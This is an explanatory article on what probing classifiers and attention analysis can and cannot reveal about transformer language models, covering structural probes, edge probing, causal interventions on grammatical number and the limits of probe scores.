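# What probing classifiers and attention analysis can and cannot reveal about neural language models

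## What is inside a language model, and what the two methods look at

A neural language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters, and whatever the model has learned about grammar or the world is in the arithmetic those parameters define. Researchers often use two simple methods to find out what the model has learned. In the first, they train a small model, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the internal numbers of the language model, which they leave unchanged. In the second, attention analysis, they look for patterns in the weights the language model uses to mix information between words.

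Both methods take little compute and are easy to over-interpret, for reasons that depend on which internal numbers each one uses. Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. An example from *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) can show how a transformer works: "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies." The plural noun "keys" stands right before "goes", a verb that has to be singular.

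### From text to hidden states

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model used in much of the research, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a row of numbers called its embedding. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the model, and the smaller one uses embeddings of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, because the rest of the design would not otherwise reflect word order. At this stage, "keys" has the same vector in every sentence where it appears in the same position.

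The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in this version of BERT. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation. After a few layers, the hidden state for "keys" depends on the whole sentence.

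Neither block throws away the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

A hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They observe that what one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 9 may well find a property that layer 2 added and no later layer has used. They also observe that rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, would not change the model's behaviour, so no single one of the 768 numbers has to mean anything by itself. Information lies along directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers, and the simplest probes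 fit a direction.

Transformers also rescale their vectors, a step called layer normalisation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that modern models rescale the input to each block, which leaves the running sum unchanged. BERT, like other early transformers, rescales the sum itself after each block, twice per layer, so pure addition describes BERT less accurately.

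After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To test subject-verb agreement, researchers hide the verb and compare the probabilities of two verb forms. In a sentence that needs "goes", the model passes if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

### The attention formula

Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, so whatever travels from "boy" to the verb travels through attention. An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in the smaller BERT. Each head multiplies every token's hidden state by three matrices of its own, which gives each token a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. To update token $i$, the head computes

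$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key, which is 64 in this BERT. Vaswani and colleagues divide them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because very large scores would leave the training procedure with almost no signal to learn from. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights $a_{ij}$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and a last matrix brings the result $o_i$ back to full length so that it can be added to the running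 sum.

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Attention analysis usually examines only which positions the head takes information from.

Value vectors differ in length, so an attention weight alone does not show how much a token contributes. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large weights on the separator, a token that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. When Kobayashi and colleagues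 multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, most of the separator's apparent importance disappeared, because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are high. They also found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights show no such trend (0.06), so common words contribute less in BERT in a way that a map of attention weights would not show.

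BERT adds two special tokens to the example sentence, which makes 12 tokens. Probes use the model's vectors for these tokens. There are 156 of them, counting the embeddings as a separate level, and they contain nearly 120,000 numbers. Attention analysis uses the 20,736 attention weights produced by the 144 heads. These weights leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks' computations. Hidden states contain the results of both, but no record of the steps that led to them.

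### BERT, its successors and rankers

Developers usually train such models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a prediction task using a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, labelled dataset for a specific task.

BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and its main task was to fill in blanks. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues did not mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, and they wanted to reduce that mismatch. A second task was to judge whether one passage actually followed another. It uses two more special tokens. The separator token, SEP,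 marks the end of each passage. The classification token, CLS, opens every input, and its final hidden state represents the whole input. Devlin and colleagues warn that this CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning adds one output layer and adjusts all the parameters, and it took at most an hour on a single Google AI chip for each of their results.

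Most current large models are decoder-only. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left, because the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Pretraining consists of predicting the next token, with no mask token. The probability of "goes" comes from the hidden state at "keys", the word before it, and the hidden state at "boy" cannot include information from the words after it. A finding about where BERT holds particular information therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to a decoder-only model.

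That is a limitation because so much of the evidence is about BERT. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles up to July 2025 on what transformers learn about syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. They attribute this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many kinds of research question. Google had also released the pretrained model for anyone to download. Decoder-only models have dominated the newer studies, but only 13% of the articles compare the two designs.

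BERT has stayed in use longer in search. A neural ranking model, or ranker, scores documents by their relevance to a query. Older formulas such as BM25 count matching words, so an engineer can trace a score back to the counts, but neural rankers have no comparable method. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) divides the field into two main families. A cross-encoder takes the query and the document as one input, with a separator between them, and outputs a single score. Every query token can exchange information with every document token. A dual encoder turns the query and the document into separate vectors and compares them, which lets a search engine compute the document vectors in advance. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-encoders the most effective models in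 the field and also the least efficient, and describes their inner mechanisms as poorly understood.

### Three questions about any internal property

When a probe recovers a property from a model's hidden states, three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the property is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. The second is whether the model uses the property, meaning that removing or altering the information inside the model changes the output. The third is whether the answers to the first two explain the output. The grammatical number of a subject, singular for "boy", is a good test case because researchers have used it to study all three questions.

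Lasri and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT and found that, for visible nouns and verbs, the hidden states at every layer remove nearly all uncertainty about grammatical number. This is unsurprising, because "boy" and "boys" already have different embeddings. When the verb is masked, the mask token's embedding carries no information about number, yet the probe keeps improving over the first seven layers until little uncertainty remains, so the information must have come from elsewhere in the sentence.

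Lasri and colleagues point out that a model can only use a property that is extractable, but may not use every property that is. To test whether BERT uses number, they erased the directions that their probes had found and ran the agreement test again, and accuracy dropped. Erasing number at the noun reduced accuracy up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb's position did so only after layer 9, which shows roughly where the information moves from the noun to the verb. When they erased the directions found on verbs at the noun instead, there was almost no effect. A probe can therefore find a valid encoding of number that has no bearing on the word in question.

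A model may do worse after a deletion only because the deletion damaged it. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed the information instead of deleting it. They reflected BERT's hidden states to the opposite side of the number directions, so that a singular subject should register as plural. When they did this to all positions at layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time. Damage alone would have left its accuracy near 50%. This is about as strong as evidence gets that a model uses information, although the test sentences all followed one template.

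Some information that can be decoded from a model fails such a test. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) broke the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a small decoder-only model, into a long list of separate features. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb when altered. Removing the plural features produced singular verbs, while the singular features had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. A probe with two labels, singular and plural, would not reveal this difference.

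Explaining the model's behavior also requires knowing how information gets from the subject to the verb. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the masked verb to the subject across a range of layers, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they blocked attention from all tokens to the subject, it fell by up to 40%. Much of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words, so a strong attention weight between verb and subject would explain only a small part of how it gets there. The route can be more direct in simpler models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on template sentences. Blocking the single link from verb to subject in one layer cut its accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, part of the information went through the other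 layer.

Probe scores are poor predictors of behaviour, and a model with a higher score is not necessarily better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover sentence structure from 32 models and compared the scores with how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They found no significant relationship across the whole benchmark. For some of its hardest sentences, they also checked whether the probe had recovered the decisive link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40 to 60% of the time. These findings are compatible with Hao and Linzen's result, which concerns one property inside one model.

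*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) comes nearer to an explanation. It traces a path from subject to prediction in the decoder-only model Pythia-1b, and a small set of components along that path accounts for most of the model's agreement behaviour. Such work is still in the minority. Only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review intervened on a model to test whether it used the information it contained. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% report recovering syntactic information.

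## How a probing classifier works and what it has found about grammar and meaning

Probing studies follow similar steps whatever property they test for. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) follows them to test whether a model's hidden states separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammaticality differs from probability. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, but people make that mistake so often that the sentence may be more probable than a correct one with an unusual meaning.

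### A probe from start to finish

A probe needs labelled data. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and Project Gutenberg books and labelled them grammatical. They damaged a copy of each sentence by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five consecutive words, and labelled the copies ungrammatical. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It classified 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged copies as grammatical.

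Next they ran the sentences through six language models and stored the hidden states. The models were frozen, meaning their parameters were left unchanged. All six were decoder-only models with one to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The probe takes one vector per sentence, so they used the hidden state at the last token, usually a punctuation mark. In a decoder-only model, only that token's hidden state can depend on the whole sentence. Other studies average several tokens' vectors or train a small component to weight them. Researchers call all of these methods pooling.

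The probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible over $N$ examples:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

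Suppose $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 for some sentence, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is grammatical. The sentence then adds 0.13 to the loss if it is grammatical and 2.13 if it is not, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a sentence lies along it. A property with more than two values needs a set of weights for each value and a softmax over the results. For a numerical property, the weighted sum is the prediction.

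Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the data, and used the other 20% to choose the penalty $\alpha$ and the best layer. The best layers tended to be in the middle of the model, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They tested the chosen probes on three benchmarks not used in training. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym label sentences individually.

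A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. This study used the language model's own probability for each sentence, adjusted for length, and compared it with the probe on accuracy and AUC (area under the curve). Accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range that the 95% confidence intervals cover across the six models.

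| Test, from Wang and colleagues | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, any two sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage over comparing probabilities is smaller on matched pairs, where the two sentences share most of their words and their probabilities are easier to compare. The advantage also depends on the construction. On subject-verb agreement, the probe picks the right sentence in 88 to 97% of pairs, compared with 79 to 88% for probability. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in, probability does better, at 82 to 89% compared with 71 to 78% for the probe.

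The comparison is a little uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the probability scores required none. Still, the probe was trained on crudely damaged sentences and then detected much subtler errors, which is hard to explain if it had only learned to spot scrambled text. It also did substantially worse than probability at picking the plausible sentence from grammatical pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", so it does not simply detect odd sentences. Probes trained on English also worked in other languages to some extent. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for probability, and 0.70 in Japanese, against 0.59. On matched pairs in Dutch, though, probability did better for all four models tested.

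Wang and colleagues also looked at how many numbers the probe needs. They joined the hidden states from all of a model's layers into one vector and trained the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The probe still worked well on BLiMP with 0.01% of the vector's entries, or about ten numbers. The same number of randomly chosen entries did worse but still had some success. Information about grammaticality is therefore spread widely, though some entries contain much more of it than others.

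### Origins of the method

This form of the method dates from a 2017 paper in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers, which they called "probes", to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues used the name "diagnostic classifier" in 2018. That year, Alexis Conneau and colleagues published a set of tasks for probing the single vector that some models produce for a whole sentence. *CxGBERT* (2020), a study of how BERT represents grammatical constructions, lists part of speech and sentence length among the early targets of probing.

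Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* distinguishes probing from tests of a model's output. Researchers can compare the probabilities of "goes" and "go" to study the model's behaviour without assuming anything about its internal workings. To use a probe, they have to choose in advance what form the information might take, such as a direction or the output of a small neural network. The result shows whether this type of probe can extract the property from the hidden states, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned it. Researchers use control tasks to address the separate problem of how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning.

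### Edge probing

Much of grammar consists of relations between words, and a probe that takes a single vector is poorly suited to them. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed edge probing to handle relations and single words in the same way. An edge is a label attached to one or two spans of consecutive tokens. For part of speech, the probe receives the vector for one word and predicts a label such as "noun" or "verb". For semantic roles, it receives the vectors for two spans, such as "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John", and should predict that Mary is the one who pushes. For coreference, it receives the vectors for two expressions, such as "Obama" and "the former president", and predicts whether they refer to the same person.

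Besides these three types of task, the study includes five more: identifying the type of a phrase, the grammatical relation between two words, the type of a named entity (a person, organisation or place), finer properties of semantic roles such as awareness, and real-world relations such as cause and effect. Researchers supply the correct spans and the probe only labels them, so its scores are not comparable with those of a full parser, which also has to find the spans.

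The first steps of the probe reduce many vectors to one. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), which applies the design to a later model, writes them out. A linear map shrinks each hidden state to 256 numbers. If $s_{i,k}$ is the result for token $i$ at layer $k$, the probe computes

$$\hat{s}_i = \sum_k \gamma_k\, s_{i,k}, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i\, \hat{s}_i$$

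The weights $\gamma_k$ mix the layers and the weights $a_i$ mix the tokens of the span. The probe learns both during training, so the $a_i$ are not the language model's attention weights. If the task has two spans, the probe joins their vectors. A small two-layer network then gives each possible label a separate probability.

The probe has access only to the tokens inside the spans. To label "Mary" as the pusher in a long sentence, it has to use what the language model has already encoded in the hidden states of "Mary" and "pushed". Some of that information may come from the words themselves rather than from context, since "Mary" is a likelier pusher than "table" in any sentence. To measure how much context adds, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the models' embeddings, which do not depend on the rest of the sentence. Another baseline could also use one or two neighbouring words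 on each side, which separates local clues from distant ones. They also built a version of ELMo, a recurrent language model that came before BERT, with random weights above its lowest layer, to see how much the architecture contributes without training.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicts. BERT with 12 layers scored about 2 points higher on average than OpenAI's first GPT model, which has a similar 12-layer design. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, scored another 1.1 points higher and beat ELMo by 2.7. The largest gain was in coreference, where BERT-large scored 7.4 points higher than ELMo, a reduction in errors of more than 40%. In general, though, context helped much more with syntax than with meaning, and the models studied improved comparatively little on embeddings alone in the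 semantic tasks.

BERT and GPT scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the probe used a mix of all the layers instead of only the top layer and the embeddings. The most useful information for these tasks was evidently in the intermediate layers, which led to the question of which layers matter for which task.

### Which layers hold which information

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order as the steps in older language software, although nobody designed BERT to work that way. In the older pipeline, one program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference, each building on the results of the one before.

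They measured location in two ways. One uses the mixing weights: if a trained probe puts most of its weight on layers 10 to 12, those layers presumably hold the information. The other uses a series of probes. The first has access only to layer 0, the embeddings, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in F1 from adding layer $\ell$, the average layer at which the probe gets its answers is

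$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, if a probe's score on a task rises by 4 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 7, the average layer, weighted by points gained, is $(2 \times 4 + 7 \times 1)/5 = 3$.

The tasks followed the order of the old pipeline: part of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. But the two measures gave different absolute positions. In BERT-large, the gains were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. One likely reason is that most examples are easy. The embeddings alone were enough to get 89% of part-of-speech tags right, so an average over all examples is a poor guide to where the model handles the difficult ones.

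Individual sentences do not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers label "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, they label it as the thing that someone smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changes from place to organisation, correctly, since Toronto here is a team. The role label, which is higher-level, therefore settles before the entity label. In another sentence, "china today" names a news organisation, but the lower layers give "today" the labels of an ordinary noun and a date. Both labels change between layers 3 and 5. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* therefore supports an average order across many sentences, not a fixed sequence of operations in each one.

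Mixing weights can also mislead because a probe multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors at different layers can have very different lengths. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that a layer with short vectors may get a large weight just to make up for their length. In XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict tokens in varying orders, the embeddings are far shorter than the hidden states in later layers. An earlier study had found high weights on XLNet's embeddings and concluded that the model relied on them heavily for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the lengths could account for this. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same problem in BERT's attention weights.

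Their remedy was to probe each layer separately and to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the states make the labels easy to learn, a probe trained on a few examples can predict most of the rest, and the message is short. The score, called compression, is

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{description length}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $K$ the number of labels. A thousand yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits without any help. If hidden states reduce that to 200 bits, compression is 5, and if they are useless it is 1. Unlike F1, the measure takes into account how much training the probe needed.

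Fayyaz and colleagues compared 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five edge-probing tasks. ELECTRA, which learns to detect words that another model has replaced, had the highest compression on every task at its best layer. For grammatical relations, its compression was 16.15, against 15.25 for BERT and 14.13 for XLNet. For coreference, it was 5.88, against 4.58 for BERT and 3.97 for XLNet. But XLNet had a slightly higher F1 than BERT on coreference, 91.34 to 91.17, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

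XLNet also concentrates the information in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. In all three models, compression rises towards the middle layers and falls towards the last. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their training tasks. BERT and XLNet are trained to turn their final hidden states back into specific words, which may push out more abstract information, while ELECTRA is trained to detect whether a word fits its context. They did not test this explanation by training otherwise identical models on different tasks. They also fine-tuned the models on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. Linguistic information was then usually concentrated in earlier layers, because the final layers lost much of it as they adapted to the new task.

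A statement such as "syntax is in layer 6" is thus valid only for one model at one stage of training. The general order, with syntax processed before semantics, has held up better. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models follow this order, and partially confirms it with different, geometric methods.

### Finding whole parse trees

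Edge probing tests one link at a time, with the words already chosen. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover the structure of an entire sentence at once. They used dependency trees, in which every word except one depends on another word, called its head. In "Boys often run", the verb "run" is at the top, and both "Boys" and "often" depend on it. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Boys" and "often" are each at distance 1 from "run" but at distance 2 from each other, even though they are adjacent in the sentence. The full set of distances determines the tree, since any two words at distance 1 are linked.

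Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that the distances between hidden states reflect the distances in the tree. A hidden state contains a great deal besides syntax, so they did not expect this to be true of the raw vectors. They looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps the relevant directions and discards the rest, and defined the distance as

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training chooses $B$ to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

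$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

Suppose a toy model has hidden states of three numbers, (1, 0, 5) for "Boys", (0, 1, 4) for "often" and (0, 0, 1) for "run". The third number might relate to position or topic. The table compares the squared distances between the words' hidden states before and after applying a matrix $B$ that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

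| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys – often | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Boys – run | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| often – run | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The loss is 5.8 with the raw vectors (each pair counts twice, giving a sum of 52, which is divided by 9) and zero with $B$. To turn distances into a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the lowest total distance. The raw vectors would give the wrong tree, with the links "Boys–often" and "often–run", while applying $B$ gives the correct one, with "Boys–run" and "often–run".

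The example also shows why the formula squares the distance. After $B$, "Boys" and "often" are at right angles as seen from "run", so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is $1 + 1 = 2$. Squared distances can match any tree in this way if each link is at right angles to all the others. Ordinary distances would not work for a verb with three dependents, because each pair of dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb to be 2 apart, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Stanford NLP reports that the squared version also performed considerably better in practice.

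Distances do not show which word in a link is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree. The shallower word in a link is the head.

They found suitable matrices for both ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's embeddings without context and simple blends of neighbouring embeddings. A flexible enough probe might learn to parse on its own, but then it should have worked on the baselines too. The trees were approximate, and Stanford NLP shows examples in which the probe attaches "the" to a verb, which no parser would do.

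Later work has varied the design. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) replaces $B$ with a rotation and a set of scaling factors, and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) drops the requirement that the map be linear. Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between probe scores and grammatical behaviour using the original probe, the rotation version and one that predicts each word's head, so their result is not specific to one design.

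*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the original probe, whose squared distances can show that two words are linked but not whether one is the subject or the object of the other. The polar probe uses direction to distinguish these relations. After the linear map, the vector from a verb to its subject should point one way and the vector from a verb to its object another. A single map then gives the links, their types and which word is the head.

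### How well structural probes work in larger models

The early studies reported average scores over ordinary text, where most linked words are close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined how probes perform on harder sentences. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two decoder-only models from 2023 with 32 layers each. They used 11,827 training sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of online texts with hand-made dependency trees, and tested the probes on 1,869 other sentences from the treebank and 80,000 artificial ones. They counted a link as correct if it appeared in the minimum spanning tree.

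The probes did much better than both the raw hidden states and a baseline that relies on word order, so the original result holds for larger models. But accuracy dropped quickly with distance. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between subject and verb lowered it by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth. For links ten levels down in the tree, the probes were only about as good as the raw hidden states.

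Structural probes did almost as well when the words were surprising as when they were predictable. If the probes mainly picked up on which words tend to occur together, they should have done noticeably worse on surprising words. This is some of the better evidence that they respond to structure rather than to familiar combinations of words.

Their weakness with nearby nouns is more serious. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the subject of "are" is "keys", but the probe tends to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well, and most of its trees for such sentences were wrong as a result. Stanford NLP had earlier shown four example sentences in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite several nouns between them, but the pattern was unreliable across thousands of sentences. BERT made somewhat fewer errors than the decoder-only models, perhaps because its hidden states can include information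 from both sides of a word.

These errors may come from the probe rather than the language model. When the nearby noun has the same number as the subject, a model assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form because both nouns agree with it, but the probe becomes less accurate because both nouns are plausible subjects. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may fail because their training data contains mostly links between adjacent words, because the model stores syntax in a form that no linear map can capture, or because the model does not represent the whole tree accurately. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, so a failed parse is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

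All of these probes use one theory of grammar, the Universal Dependencies scheme. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested a prediction from another, Noam Chomsky's Minimalist programme, in 13 decoder-only models from four families, including Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In this theory, sentences are built in units called phases, and some embedded clauses contain more phases than others. The theory predicts that a finite clause ("she saw that he left") creates the largest separation between the words on either side of its boundary, an infinitival clause ("she wanted him to leave") a smaller one, and a bare clause ("she saw him leave") the smallest. Finite clauses showed the largest separation in all 13 models and, in the typical model, at 94% of the layers with a significant effect. The difference between infinitival and bare clauses was weaker, and was clear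 in only 10 of the 13 models.

### From syntax to meaning

The polar probe has also found structure in what a text describes. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave language models short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The objects and the relations between them form a graph, and the question was whether that graph is decodable from the hidden states. After a linear map $B$, the vector between two objects is $\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$. Its length should reflect how many steps apart the two are in the graph. Its direction should match a learned vector $p_r$ for the relation that holds between them, such as "left of", as measured by the cosine of the angle:

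$$\cos(\delta_{ij}, p_r) = \frac{\delta_{ij} \cdot p_r}{\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert \, \lVert p_r \rVert}$$

Besides spatial layouts, the study covers the order of variables by size, who does what to whom, family trees and metro maps. Since related objects tend to appear close together in a description, a probe could score well just by detecting which words are neighbours. The researchers therefore put the relations in random order, added a list of all the objects at the end, always in the same order, and took the hidden states from that list. For each type of graph, they trained on 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each and tested on 50 new graphs.

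In the middle layers (12 to 15) of Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true distances reached about 0.8. For the type of relation, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. Probes on the same architecture with random weights scored close to zero, so the result depends on what the model learned in training. Scores rose steadily across copies of OLMo-7B released from successive points in its training. They also rose with size across the Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

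Scores fell as the graphs grew. For metro maps and for who does what to whom, adding two objects cut the score for relation types by more than half. Giving the objects new names also reduced accuracy substantially, although it stayed well above chance. New wordings of the relations did less harm. For family trees, the probe scored well on relation type even in the first layers, probably because names like "Amelia" and "James" reveal gender, which separates "mother of" from "father of". That part of the score reflects vocabulary rather than an understanding of the description. Family trees and metro maps do not fit exactly into a flat space with one direction per relation, so for them this kind of probe can be right only locally.

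Besides decoding, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about the graphs and found that larger probe errors went with lower scores for the right answer. They then converted the relation directions back into the model's own space and added them to the hidden state of the correct answer's token. This shifted the probability of a correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers, which is evidence that the model uses those directions.

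It is not obvious why linear probes should work so often. One possible explanation comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They propose that models store structured information by combining a vector for each item, $f$, with a vector for its role, $r$, and adding up the results:

$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}\Big) + b$$

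Each product $f_i r_i^{\top}$ is a table of numbers, "vec" lays the table out as a single row, and $W$ and $b$ map that row into the model's space. "The actor will see the chef" becomes the sum of three products: "actor" with the role of subject, "see" with verb and "chef" with object. "The chef will see the actor" contains the same words but gives a different sum. Multiplying the summed table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other two leaves only the vector for "actor", which is the subject of the first sentence. This operation is linear, so if hidden states have this form, a linear probe can carry it out.

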